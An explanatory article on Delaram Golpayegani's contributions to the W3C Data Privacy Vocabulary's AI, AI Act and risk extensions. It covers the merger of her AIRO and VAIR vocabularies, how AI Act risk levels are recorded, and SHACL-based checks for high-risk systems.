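# Delaram Golpayegani's work on the AI and risk extensions of the W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary

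## The Data Privacy Vocabulary and Golpayegani's role in it

The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) is a free public set of terms for describing how organisations use data and technology, in a form software can read. It has been developed since 2018 by a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards. The group began with the terms of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in 2024 extended the vocabulary to artificial intelligence and the EU's AI Act. Delaram Golpayegani, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, is the sole listed author of the AI Act part. The group has also merged AIRO and VAIR, two vocabularies of AI risk from her doctoral research, into the DPV's terms for AI and risk.

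The DPV addresses a practical problem for organisations, which have to document the same system several times. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. Because of the GDPR, its data protection officer records what data it collects about applicants, why it collects them and who can see them. Because of the AI Act, someone else, often in another department, records the system's purpose and risks. The two files cover much the same facts, but one may have "recruitment support" where the other has "candidate screening". A lawyer can see that these are the same activity, but a conventional program can't. A language model would probably guess right, but an auditor with four hundred such files needs an answer that is the same every time and that anyone can trace. The DPV offers shared terms for such records. According to *Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV)* (2024), the paper that presents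 version 2.0, people can use it to describe the processing of personal data in a form that is machine-readable, based on standards and interoperable, meaning that different programs can exchange it. Pandit, Krog and Esteves (2024), in *Primer*, trace the group's work to a W3C workshop, which found no standard vocabulary for personal data and its handling and no list of purposes that worked outside a single domain.

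### How a DPV statement works

The DPV builds on RDF (Resource Description Framework), a W3C standard for stating facts as subject, relation and object. A company that sends out a newsletter to sell its products could record the purpose like this:

`ex:Newsletter dpv:hasPurpose dpv:DirectMarketing`

The company makes up the first name for its own activity and takes the relation and the object from the DPV. The prefix `dpv:` abbreviates a web address, so every DPV term written in full is a web address. Nobody else will use that address to name something different, and a reader can follow it to the definition. If the company's mailing contractor also writes `dpv:DirectMarketing`, a program can match the two records without interpreting any prose. The two firms need not run their marketing the same way, because the aim, according to Pandit and colleagues, is agreement on the concept "even though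 they might apply it differently within their own use-cases".

A second W3C standard, SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), arranges concepts as broader and narrower. Direct marketing comes under `dpv:Marketing`, so a program that looks for all marketing activities can follow the link and find the newsletter, even though it is labelled only as direct marketing. Hierarchies can have several levels. Personal data includes sensitive personal data, which includes the special categories that the GDPR gives extra protection, which in turn include genetic data. Writers can be as specific as their facts allow and use general terms for the rest. Those who don't need RDF can take the terms as a plain spreadsheet list, but they lose most of these links.

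Web identifiers also help when definitions change. Since version 2.0, the group has given each release its own set of addresses, alongside an unnumbered address that always leads to the latest release. In version 2.3, the group narrowed the meaning of `ServiceProvision` and placed it under a new, broader term, `ServiceManagement` (W3C DPVCG, *Changelog for DPV 2.3*, 2026). An older record that used `ServiceProvision` through the unnumbered address may now state something narrower than its writer meant, while a record tied to version 2.2 keeps its original meaning.

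### The core and its extensions

The DPV core contains the concepts common to most laws and projects, including purpose, data, processing, entities, legal basis, risk, technology and rights. The group keeps these concepts independent. For example, it defines a purpose such as optimisation without specifying which data are used or how they are processed, so a company can change its data without redefining its purpose.

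The DPV joins these pieces together with a concept called `Process`. A process can link a purpose to certain data, certain operations and the people responsible. It can also contain other processes. For example, the process for a customer database might contain one for storage by a contractor and another for marketing. `Process` is optional, but Pandit and colleagues warn that a compliance tool designed around it may give wrong results on data arranged differently. To be comparable, two records therefore have to use the same terms and connect them in the same way.

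Around the core stand the extensions, separate sets of terms that add detail for one technology, topic or law. These are the parts that matter most for AI:

| Part | Prefix | What it holds | Example term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | `dpv` | Concepts common to many laws and uses | `dpv:Purpose` |
| Technology extension | `tech` | Technologies, their functions and documents | `tech:Capability` |
| AI extension | `ai` | AI techniques, capabilities, systems and measures that belong to no particular law | `ai:BiasDetection` |
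| RISK extension | `risk` | Risks, their sources, consequences, impacts, levels and controls | `risk:Deception` |
| GDPR extension | `eu-gdpr` | Terms from the GDPR | `eu-gdpr:BalancingTest` |
| AI Act extension | `eu-aiact` | Terms taken or interpreted from the AI Act | `eu-aiact:AIProvider` |

The layers build on one another. The technology extension has a general concept of capability, or what a technology can do, and the AI extension narrows it to AI. Golpayegani (2026), in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, then adds capabilities identified in the Act, such as inferring people's emotions from biometric data. Similarly, the core defines risk as any potential negative event, and the AI Act extension has a narrower `Risk` that combines the probability of harm with its severity. A developer outside Europe can therefore use the `ai` and `risk` terms to describe a system without adopting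 the EU's definitions. By February 2026 the whole collection held 9,982 concepts, more than half of them in the extension for locations.

AI did not fit well into this structure before version 2.0, because `dpv:Purpose` and the other general terms covered only the processing of personal data. A factory system that inspects welds and uses no personal data was out of scope. The W3C DPVCG explains in its *Changelog for DPV 2.0* (2024) why it removed this limit. The EU's Data Governance Act regulates personal and non-personal data using the same concepts, including legal basis. The AI Act and the EU's NIS2 directive on network security concern technologies, but they also rely on purposes, risks and protective measures, for which the DPV already had terms. Many of these technologies also use personal data. The group therefore widened its existing definitions to cover any data or technology instead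 of creating a second set of terms.

The group considered this a minor and compatible change, because hardly anyone uses a term like `Purpose` by itself. A record that also contains `dpv:hasPersonalData` is as clear as before. The group's view seems fair, although the change asks more of the person writing the record, because a purpose on its own no longer implies personal data. Pandit (2024) announced the finished version on 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force. The AI extension and the AI Act extension were both new in that release.

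### The duties that the records have to serve

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the DPIA, the controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them.

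The AI Act divides responsibility differently. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private, non-professional purposes. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which Article 6 defines partly through product safety laws and partly through a list of sensitive uses that includes ranking job applicants. Article 27 also requires some deployers of these systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). They are chiefly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, along with deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses software to rank job applicants would therefore generally need a FRIA, but an ordinary shop using the same software would not.

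In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer will normally also be the controller of the applicants' data. But a provider that trains its model on personal data may well be the controller for that training, and a deployer whose system handles no personal data is not a controller for that system. A record that serves both laws must therefore be able to give one organisation several roles, each tied to a particular activity.

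### The group behind the vocabulary

The W3C Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group (DPVCG) set its official start for 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. Its mission then was to create a taxonomy of privacy terms, according to W3C's *Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group created*. Its current mission, as stated in W3C DPVCG's *Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group*, explicitly includes AI technologies. Anyone with a free W3C account can join. Harshvardhan Pandit, who edits the core specification, and Beatriz Esteves of Ghent University chair the group.

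Members meet online for an hour a week and do most of the work through GitHub, where anyone can raise an issue about a missing or faulty term. The vocabulary depends on a small circle of regulars, most of them academics. The group has 118 participants representing 53 organisations, but the release notes for version 2.2 thank only twelve members. W3C DPVCG's *DPVCG Meeting Call* (2024) records six people, Golpayegani among them, going through open issues on file formats and out-of-date diagrams a few weeks before the release of version 2.0.

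The group makes decisions by consensus. Under its charter, a participant who has clear technical reasons can object to a meeting's decision within seven days of its publication. If the group stays divided, its most established contributors choose between the alternatives, and the charter encourages the losing side to develop its own version instead of blocking progress. The charter includes the AI Act in the group's scope because AI systems can involve personal data. W3C DPVCG states that judging legal compliance is out of scope. The group only provides the means to represent the relevant information, so a company's statement that its system is not high-risk can be correctly written in DPV and still be wrong.

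Each finished DPV specification is titled "Final Community Group Report" and published on the W3C's website, but it is not a W3C standard and is not on the W3C's standards track. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires anyone to use the DPV, and no regulator has to accept a record written in it, so any authority it has must come from people finding it useful.

### What Golpayegani has contributed

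Golpayegani's most visible role is in the AI Act extension. She edits it with Pandit and is its only listed author, with Esteves, Georg Krog, Arthit Suriyawongkul and Pandit among the named contributors. The agenda in W3C DPVCG's *DPVCG Meeting 12 NOV 2025* (2025) lists the AI Act item under her, Krog and Pandit, though she does not chair the group. She is also the fifth of six authors of the DPV 2.0 paper, after Pandit, Esteves, Krog and Paul Ryan and before Julian Flake. Version 2.1 of the core specification, Esteves, Golpayegani and colleagues (2025), *Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV)*, has the same six authors, with Pandit as sole editor.

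Her work on AI risk predates the DPV's move into AI. She published AIRO with Pandit and Dave Lewis in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and the DPV dealt only with personal data. AIRO became the centre of her doctoral thesis at Trinity, Golpayegani (2025), *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, which Lewis supervised with Pandit and Declan O'Sullivan as co-supervisors. She argues there that providers and deployers lacked software tools for the Act's duties on risk management, documentation and registration, and she offers open vocabularies and methods to fill the gap. The official European standards meant to spell out those duties did not yet exist, so she worked from existing international AI standards that she considered strong candidates for adoption. That was reasonable at the time, but it means parts of the design depend on a guess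 about what the European standards would contain.

The W3C DPVCG congratulated Golpayegani and Esteves on their doctorates in the DPV 2.1 release notes (*Releases*) and called their theses "instrumental in the development of the DPV specifications". This is good evidence that Golpayegani's thesis contributed to the vocabulary, but weaker evidence of the quality of the result, because it comes from close colleagues, one of whom co-supervised her.

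Golpayegani is now a research fellow at Trinity's School of Computer Science and at the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre for digital media technology. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani* also lists her work on FORSEE, an EU-funded project on what makes an AI application a success for society, and her membership of the Irish, European and international standards committees on AI. The European committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards that she had to anticipate in her thesis.

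## How AIRO and VAIR were merged into the extensions

Golpayegani's two earlier vocabularies were AIRO (AI Risk Ontology) and VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks). AIRO contains general concepts, such as an AI system's purpose, and the relations between them. VAIR adds specific entries under those concepts, such as filtering job applications. The community group reviewed both in November 2024 and put the results into version 2.1 of the DPV. It kept most of the concepts it discussed but rearranged many of them.

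### AIRO's chain of risk

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis based AIRO in 2022 on the proposed AI Act and the risk management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The proposal indicated what organisations would have to document about an AI system, and the standards supplied an established vocabulary for risk.

Part of AIRO describes the system itself. Its concepts include the system's purpose, the domain in which people use it, its capabilities, the organisations that develop and operate it, and the people subject to its outputs. Golpayegani later used five such concepts in a test for high-risk systems. The rest of AIRO describes what could go wrong, in a chain:

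`risk source → risk → consequence → impact`

Suppose a software firm trains an applicant-ranking tool on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The skewed data are the risk source. The risk is that the tool ranks women too low, and the consequence is that qualified women get no interview. The impact is the harm to them, including lost income and unequal treatment. A control is a measure that changes something in this chain. The firm could rebalance its data, which acts on the source, or an employer using the tool could have a recruiter reread the rejected applications, which acts on the consequence.

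Separating the links helps because different organisations can often act on different ones. But the boundaries between links aren't always obvious. For example, the skewed data could equally count as the risk, and the low ranking of women as its consequence. The group had to deal with this ambiguity when it merged the vocabularies.

### What VAIR adds

*VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, arranges its entries in 21 lists, which cover domains, purposes, techniques, risk sources, consequences, impacts, controls, levels of automation and other topics. Each list belongs to an AIRO concept and uses SKOS for its hierarchy.

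Many VAIR entries follow the AI Act closely. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits and services. VAIR has a separate purpose for each of those four actions, and another four for healthcare services. For hiring, it separates placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so an employer whose software only filters applications can record that purpose alone.

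VAIR's lists cover less in areas where the Act has less to regulate. It has eleven domains, including asylum management and the administration of justice, but none for farming or entertainment. VAIR is also an unofficial draft with some inconsistencies, so the group had to tidy the lists as well as copy them. For example, the purpose "Making Contract Termination Decision" appears twice under the same web address, with two different definitions.

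### Building the legal terms first

The AI Act's definitions entered the DPV before VAIR's lists did. According to the W3C DPVCG minutes of 29 November 2023, Golpayegani had by then collected the Article 3 definitions in a spreadsheet. She had three versions to compare, from the European Commission, the Council and the Parliament, and some definitions conflicted with those from ISO and the OECD. She also proposed a separate AI extension because so many concepts were specific to AI, and the group agreed. According to DPVCG's *Meeting minutes* from another session, she expected the clause numbers to change but not the definitions, and planned to add AIRO and VAIR once she finished work on them.

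The first general AI terms followed in spring 2024. *AI Technology Concepts* (Golpayegani and Pandit, 2026) dates the entries for `ai:AI` and `ai:Capability` to 28 April 2024 and lists Golpayegani as their only contributor. On 1 May, she told the group that she could propose AIRO and VAIR for integration in about a month. The W3C DPVCG minutes also record a plan to fill the AI extension from the two vocabularies and from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology. By the group's meeting on 3 July, the target for submitting AIRO and VAIR and mapping them to the DPV had moved to the end of that month.

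Version 2.0 therefore had dozens of terms from the AI Act, but the underlying AI extension had only seven: AI, AI system, capability, measure, model, risk and technique. Someone could record that a company was an importer under the Act, but DPV had no term for a neural network.

### The reviews of November 2024

The group tracked the merger as issue 143 on GitHub and did the detailed work in a shared spreadsheet. At the first review, on 5 November, tabs whose names began with "review-" were ready for discussion, according to W3C DPVCG. A week later, seven people, including Golpayegani and Pandit, went through the proposals tab by tab. The W3C DPVCG minutes of that second meeting are the best account of what happened to each part.

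Most of AIRO was accepted. Pandit, who chaired the meeting, recommended replacing AIRO's lifecycle "phase" with "stage" because ISO/IEC 22989 uses "stage" and because stages are more clearly separate from one another than phases. He also proposed new relations for a technology's input and output data, so that the core could keep describing data in its legal context. One AIRO concept, `Change`, remained undecided. It refers to the Act's requirement to assess changes to a system, and Golpayegani was to reconsider it.

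VAIR needed more rearranging. The group accepted its techniques unchanged, along with most of its capabilities, which Pandit had grouped under broader headings. Its ways of supplying a system, such as software, already existed in the technology extension. Pandit wanted the types of organisation in the DPV core so that they could be used for other laws. The domains were also useful elsewhere, but Golpayegani wanted them available for describing the Act's high-risk categories, so the group considered adding a note that they might move later.

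The extensions left out some terms. Pandit couldn't find a source for `SensitiveAttributeInference`, the capability to infer things like a person's religion. Golpayegani thought it probably came from the Parliament's version of the Act. Pandit considered it too specific, since a record can already combine the DPV's terms for inferring and for sensitive data. Dropping it seems sensible, although a record now needs two statements instead of one.

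The group also postponed `MultiAgentSystem`, because "agent" means a representative in law and something different in AI. It hoped to return to the question in version 2.2, but didn't address it until version 2.3, in February 2026. According to W3C DPVCG, that release added `Agent` and `LegalAgent` to the core, `SoftwareAgent` to the technology extension and `AIAgent` to the AI extension. The release still has no `ai:MultiAgentSystem`, which is a noticeable gap now that companies run multiple AI agents together.

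VAIR's purposes were the hardest list to merge. Golpayegani had begun to fit them into the DPV's existing purposes but couldn't see how to align them. Pandit preferred a few broad headings with plenty of detail under each, so that purposes would be easier to select, and offered to take a look. Pandit (2024) put the merger on the agenda again for 19 November.

Some of VAIR's purposes may have been added to extensions other than the AI ones. According to W3C DPVCG, version 2.1 introduced draft extensions for six sectors, including education, public services and law enforcement. The law enforcement extension's term `ImmigrationDocumentVerification` is very close to VAIR's "Verifying Authenticity Of Travel Document". But both could reflect the same practices, so the similarity doesn't establish that one came from the other.

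The table compares some AIRO and VAIR concepts with their counterparts in version 2.3. The match for lie detection and image generation is by meaning only, because VAIR also has a separate list of capabilities.

| AIRO or VAIR concept | DPV counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle phase (AIRO) | `ai:LifecycleStage` | New name, under a general stage for any technology |
| AI techniques (VAIR) | `ai:Technique` | Accepted without changes |
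| AI capabilities (VAIR) | `ai:Capability` | Extra headings, such as `ai:LanguageCapability` |
| Profiling (VAIR) | `ai:Profiling` | Comes under both AI capabilities and `dpv:Profiling` |
| Detecting lies (VAIR purpose) | `ai:LieDetection` | A capability, so the record needs a separate purpose |
| Generating image content (VAIR purpose) | `ai:ImageGeneration` | A capability, and no longer mentions manipulating images |
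| Risk sources, consequences and impacts (VAIR) | `ai:RiskConcept` | One hierarchy in place of separate lists |
| Risk control (AIRO) | `risk:mitigates` and similar relations | A choice of 22 relations, including detecting and eliminating |

In the image row, VAIR's purpose covers "generation or manipulation", but the DPV defines content generation as making new content rather than merely transforming existing content. A tool that puts a politician's face on someone else's body could fall under the VAIR term and arguably outside the DPV one. Its owner would need to add another term, such as the AI Act extension's `eu-aiact:DeepFake`, to make the record clear.

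### Joining two vocabularies of risk

The risk terms had to fit into an existing RISK extension with a background in data protection. In *A Semantic Specification for Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIA)*, Pandit found in 2022 that the DPV had too few risk concepts, all of them abstract, to record a DPIA properly. He built a risk ontology from ISO 31000, a family of general risk management standards. He chose ISO 31000 over FAIR, a business method that already had an ontology, because the ISO documents were standardised and applied worldwide. He hoped the work would lead to impact assessments shared with later laws on AI and cybersecurity.

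The RISK extension was therefore large before AIRO and VAIR were merged into the extensions. Judging by the W3C DPVCG changelog for version 2.0, it had 393 terms beforehand and 369 afterwards, because the group removed the names of many assessment methods. Like RISK, AIRO drew on ISO's risk standards, so the two already shared much of their structure.

They differed on where to put a particular event. VAIR lists risk sources, consequences and impacts separately, but an event can belong in several of these lists. At the November review, Golpayegani wasn't sure how to model the specific risks, and Pandit hadn't yet reviewed the tab covering them. He described how he was already putting all the events in one table and marking each with S, R, C or I to show whether it can be a risk source, risk, consequence or impact.

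The published AI extension marks data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data, as a potential risk source, risk and consequence. The relation used in a record, such as `risk:hasRiskSource` or `dpv:hasConsequence`, determines which role applies. This suits real cases better than fixed lists, because a break-in at one company can lead to poisoned data, which then leads to failures at another. However, two assessors can correctly give the same event different roles, so a program that compares their records has to check the relations as well as the terms. The same flexibility matters when organisations use the chain for impact assessments under both laws.

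The meeting also covered a disagreement over the definition of "risk". Georg Krog reported that European standards bodies were having trouble because the ISO 31000 definition was incompatible with the Act's requirements. Golpayegani pointed out that ISO's definition is generic, unlike the Act's. She and Pandit thought the DPV's general definition was mostly compatible with the Act's, but Pandit wanted to check with Lewis. The two are compatible in that a record can include the likelihood and severity that the Act's definition combines. But the general definition doesn't require either, so a risk recorded only in general terms may lack what the Act requires.

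### General concepts above legal ones

The main design decision dates from the November 2023 meeting, when the group proposed keeping the AI Act's definitions in the AI Act extension and putting general ones, such as ISO's, elsewhere in the DPV. Golpayegani and Pandit describe the legal terms as building on the general terms. The general `ai:AISystem` is thus broader than `eu-aiact:AISystem`, which is for systems as the Act defines them.

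A system can fit the general term for an AI system without fitting the AI Act's term. The general term has three alternative definitions. ISO's covers any engineered system that generates outputs such as recommendations for objectives that humans define. The OECD's and the EU Publications Office's emphasise autonomy and adaptation more, and the OECD's requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs. The Act's wording is close to the OECD's, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. For example, a program that adds up job applicants' points for each qualification, using fixed rules written by a manager, arguably fits ISO's wording but falls outside the Act. Because the terms are separate, the program's owner can describe it as AI without conceding that the Act applies.

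The arrangement also protects records against changes in the law, because the group can revise the legal term if the EU amends its definition and leave the general term unchanged. As elsewhere in the DPV, a search for the broader term can also find records that use the narrower one.

However, a record that contains only `ai:AISystem` won't turn up in a search for systems under the Act, even if the Act plainly applies to the system. Writers also have to choose between two terms that differ only in their prefix. And because the general term can be used under any of three definitions, two firms may mean slightly different things by it. These drawbacks seem acceptable in a vocabulary meant for use under many laws, but they leave more work to whoever writes the record.

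At the November 2024 review, Golpayegani pointed out that the AI Act relies on the GDPR's definition of profiling. The group put a simple definition, the use of AI to build a profile of a person or group, in the AI extension. Pandit proposed keeping the GDPR's definition in the GDPR extension, and the group put off adding a version for the AI Act until someone needed it, which avoided a third legal term with the same meaning.

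### How much the extensions grew, and who added what

The totals in the changelogs show when the growth happened. Reversing the additions and removals listed in DPVCG's *Changelog for DPV 2.2* (2025) gives the figures for version 2.1.

| Version | AI extension | AI Act extension | RISK extension |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 | 17 | 87 | 369 |
| 2.1 | 208 | 115 | 549 |
| 2.2 | 211 | 125 | 550 |
| 2.3 | 257 | 191 | 565 |

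The AI extension grew most in version 2.1, the release that incorporated AIRO and VAIR. Many of its entries are dated 1 December 2024, shortly after the reviews, which fits the timing of the merger. The RISK extension gained 180 terms in the same release, but the totals don't show how many came from VAIR.

The lists of added terms overstate the number of new concepts because they include names for sections of files, such as `core-classes` and `serialisation-html`. These names account for 10 of the 17 entries in the first AI extension and 14 of the 87 in the first AI Act extension. Corrections also appear as additions. Version 2.2 lists six new AI terms, but three are new names for old ones and one is a file section, which leaves two new concepts.

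Repetition also adds to the number of terms. The AI extension has the same 15 data-risk terms, such as biased, outdated or incomplete data, for each of three kinds of data, making 45 in total. Golpayegani and Pandit describe the three kinds as training, testing and validation data, but the terms cover input, testing and validation data, so there is no exact term for outdated training data.

Much of the extensions' later growth came from sources other than AIRO and VAIR. Of the 47 AI terms added in version 2.3, at least 20 come from the EU Publications Office's taxonomy of AI, including those for large language models and generative AI. In the AI Act extension, 57 of the 68 additions in that release are terms for high-risk or prohibited systems and their legal categories.

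Golpayegani's share is still large, judging by the contributors listed for each definition in the AI extension. Of the first 166 classes in its alphabetical index, 149 credit her and 98 credit only her. She shares 16 terms for bias with Daniel Doherty, who supplied categories from an ISO standard, and 35 other terms with Pandit, one of which also credits three other people. Most of the remaining 17 classes are credited to Pandit alone, including several of the broad headings he added during the merger.

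Many of the entries that list only Golpayegani as contributor cite ISO/IEC 22989 as their source. For these, she selected the concepts and fitted them into the hierarchy, but didn't invent them or write their definitions. A contributor's name also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the entry. In version 2.3, `ai:DialogueManagement` has the definition of automatic summarisation, "shortening a portion of content such as text", apparently through a copying mistake. This doesn't affect software that matches web addresses, but a person who looks up the term will get the wrong meaning.

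In May 2025, when Krog was preparing his own spreadsheet of AI Act concepts, Pandit reminded the group that AIRO and VAIR were already in the AI and AI Act extensions. According to W3C DPVCG, he also pointed to TAIR, an ADAPT Centre project with further relevant work. The group asked Golpayegani and Julio Hernandez to share TAIR's results so that Krog's proposal could build on them without repeating the work.

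## Describing an AI system and recording its risk level under the AI Act

The applicant-ranking tool from the earlier examples is a convenient case for trying out the merged terms. Suppose it reads CVs, predicts how well each applicant would do the job and gives the employer's recruiters a ranked list. Annex III of the AI Act, its list of sensitive uses, includes systems for recruiting or selecting people in point 4(a). A record of the tool could look like this:

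```
ex:RankingTool a eu-aiact:AISystem ;
    dpv:hasPurpose ex:RankApplicants ;
    airo:hasCapability ai:Profiling ;
    tech:hasProvider ex:SoftwareFirm ;
    tech:hasDeployer ex:Employer ;
    airo:hasAISubject ex:JobApplicants ;
    dpv:hasStatus eu-aiact:PlacedOnEUMarket ;
    skos:broader eu-aiact:HighRiskAISystem-AnnexIII-4-a ;
    eu-aiact:hasRiskLevel eu-aiact:RiskLevelHigh-A6-2 ;
    dpv:hasLawfulness eu-aiact:AIActComplianceUnknown .
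```

ex:RankApplicants a eu-aiact:IntendedPurpose .
ex:SoftwareFirm a eu-aiact:AIProvider .
ex:Employer a eu-aiact:AIDeployer .
```

The word `a` means "is a", and each semicolon introduces another fact about the same thing. The software firm created the names with the prefix `ex:`. The relations for the capability and the affected people come from AIRO, since RDF lets a writer mix vocabularies. `skos:broader` is the SKOS link to a more general concept, and the remaining terms are in DPV 2.3.

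In her thesis, Golpayegani distinguishes a system's purpose, the end goal of using it, from the Act's "intended purpose", which also includes the context and conditions of use. Under the Act, the intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a firm that advertises its tool as a way to find the best candidates can't record it as a filing aid. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 seem to follow the same approach. According to *Is your AI System high risk* (2026), a guide to them by the law firm Matheson, providers must describe any limits on use clearly and consistently across all their materials.

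Matheson explains that an employer can take on a provider's duties after buying a high-risk tool, by putting its own name on the tool or substantially modifying it. The same can happen if the employer gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank applicants. The employer would then need `eu-aiact:AIProvider` in its record as well as `eu-aiact:AIDeployer`.

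`PlacedOnEUMarket` means the firm has made the tool available in the EU for the first time. An employer that built a tool only for itself would use `PutIntoServiceInEU` instead, because that term also covers a system's first use by its maker.

The firm records compliance separately from risk. In the AI Act extension, Golpayegani provides three values for compliance (`AIActCompliant`, `AIActNonCompliant` and `AIActComplianceUnknown`) and states that the extension does not define the requirements, so the value only records a claim about compliance.

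### Risk levels and legal clauses

The extension arranges the Act's risk levels like this:

```
RiskLevelProhibited
RiskLevelPermitted
    RiskLevelHigh
        RiskLevelHigh-A6-1
        RiskLevelHigh-A6-2
    RiskLevelNotHigh
        RiskLevelTransparencyRequired
        RiskLevelMinimal
```

The two broad levels, permitted and not high, are for recording partial results. A firm that has checked its system against the bans in Article 5, but hasn't yet looked at Article 6, can record that the system is permitted and leave the more specific level open. Another term, `HighRiskAIAssessment`, represents the assessment that led to the recorded level.

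The hierarchy fits the Act less well on transparency. `RiskLevelTransparencyRequired` is only for systems that are not high-risk, but Article 50 can also require transparency for high-risk systems. If the ranking tool also interviewed applicants through a chatbot, the provider would have to make sure applicants knew they were talking to a machine. The high-risk label would still be correct, but the firm would have to record the transparency duty some other way.

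Before version 2.3, the two high-risk labels were `RiskLevelHighAnnexI` and `RiskLevelHighAnnexIII`. W3C DPVCG replaced them with labels for Article 6(1) and Article 6(2), the clauses that make a system high-risk, and told existing users to switch. The new labels are more accurate because a system covered by an annex isn't always high-risk. Annex I lists product safety laws, such as the one on toys, but an AI toy is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the toy law also requires an outside body to assess it. A system covered by Annex III can also be exempt under Article 6(3).

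The same release added a term for each of the 20 entries in Annex I, the 25 in Annex III and the eight prohibitions then in Article 5. The firm can now name the clause that applies, as in the record above, which uses `HighRiskAISystem-AnnexIII-4-a`. But the clause and the risk level are recorded separately, so a careless writer could link the tool to point 4(a) and still give it `RiskLevelMinimal`. The extension has no published rule that would detect the contradiction.

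Some definitions contain mistakes. The one for `RiskLevelHigh-A6-2` cites Article 6(1) but describes Annex III, which belongs to Article 6(2), so a program that prints the definition in a compliance report will give the wrong article. The terms for the AI Office and for product manufacturers have a modification date of July 2027, which is still in the future.

More seriously, the definitions of the 20 Annex I terms mention the products and safety components covered by each law but leave out the need for a third-party assessment. Someone who relied on the definition alone could wrongly label a simple AI toy high-risk.

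### Five questions for Annex III

In *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023) looked for the smallest set of facts that would identify an Annex III use, and arrived at five. The table applies these to the ranking tool. Its last column gives the rule for point 4(a) from Golpayegani's thesis, which updates the work to match the final Act.

| Question | Ranking tool | Answers that fit point 4(a) |
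|---|---|---|
| In which domain do people use the system? | Employment | Employment |
| What is its purpose? | Evaluating job candidates | Any of eight recruitment purposes |
| What capability does it use? | Profiling | Any |
| Who deploys it? | An employer | Any |
| Who is subject to it? | Job applicants | Any natural person, including applicants and candidates |

The ranking tool fits, so it is likely to be high-risk. Only three of the five answers matter here, but the other two matter in other cases. Software that allocates tasks to employees fits point 4(b) if it analyses their behaviour or personality, but not if it just gives the next job to whoever is free. Software that decides who gets public benefits fits point 5(a) only if a public authority, or someone acting for one, deploys it.

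Golpayegani found the five concepts by marking up each Annex III category by hand, grouping the ideas that recurred and removing those she didn't need to tell the categories apart. The 2023 version used the text that EU governments had agreed in November 2022. For the thesis she applied the concepts to five versions of the Act, from the Commission's 2021 proposal to the final text, and found that they could distinguish the categories in all five. This is reasonable evidence that the scheme can still work after the Act is amended, but weaker evidence that other people would apply it in the same way, since she did the annotation herself.

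Several categories can't be expressed as a single combination. Golpayegani had to split point 4(b) and the points on emergency services and elections into two rules each. For lie detectors, lie detection can be the capability, or it can be the purpose with emotion recognition as the capability. She also discusses VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. It probably falls under the law enforcement category for predicting who will become a victim of crime, but it could also fall under public benefits if police protection counts as "essential public assistance". The five questions help to identify the point in dispute, but a lawyer still has to settle it.

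A record can also point to the wrong clause if it keeps a number from before the final Act. The worked example in the 2023 presentation is a police system that assesses suspects' past criminal behaviour, and Golpayegani and colleagues placed it under point 6(e). In the final Act, point 6(d) covers assessing past criminal behaviour, and 6(e) covers profiling during criminal investigations.

Golpayegani also tried the approach on two Annex I laws, on toys and medical devices. The five concepts weren't enough, because she also had to record whether the AI was the product itself or a safety component. She judged the result inconclusive for Annex I as a whole.

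She needed eight concepts for the prohibitions, dropping the deployer and adding the data, the place of use, the consequence and the impact. Suppose the ranking tool also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews. The Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and her rule for that ban requires the place of use to be a workplace or an educational institution. Whether an applicant on camera at home is "in the workplace" is a question of law, so two people could record the place of use differently and get different answers.

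### Automating the test

Golpayegani turned the Annex III rules into patterns in SHACL, a W3C language for checking whether RDF data fits a stated pattern. A SHACL checker gives details only when data fails, so she wrote each rule in reverse, requiring that a system not have the high-risk combination of facts. If the ranking tool has that combination, it fails the check and the error message shows the clause, which helps anyone who has to defend a classification. None of the three online checkers she reviewed for the thesis showed the specific clause behind its result.

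Golpayegani tested each pattern on two invented systems, one that met the clause and one that didn't. This is a sensible check for programming errors, but it can't show whether her reading of Annex III is legally right or whether firms would describe real systems accurately enough for the patterns to work. She acknowledges that the method relies on a correct description of the system.

The printed pattern for police profiling also has a gap. It specifies which kind of purpose the system must have, but doesn't require the record to contain one. Under SHACL's rules, a missing value can't violate a condition about its type, so a nearly empty record would count as high-risk. That errs on the side of caution, and it shouldn't affect the web tool she built around the patterns, where the user answers all five questions by choosing from lists. ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, the tool's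 online page, warns that the tool offers only guidance and doesn't check for prohibited practices.

A mismatch of vocabularies could cause the opposite error. The patterns match systems described as `airo:AISystem`, with purposes and domains from VAIR. The record at the start of this section uses `eu-aiact:AISystem`, so a checker would find no system to test and report no failures. Because the rules are in reverse, a result with no failures means that the system is not high-risk. Running the old patterns on DPV records therefore requires translating either the patterns or the records first.

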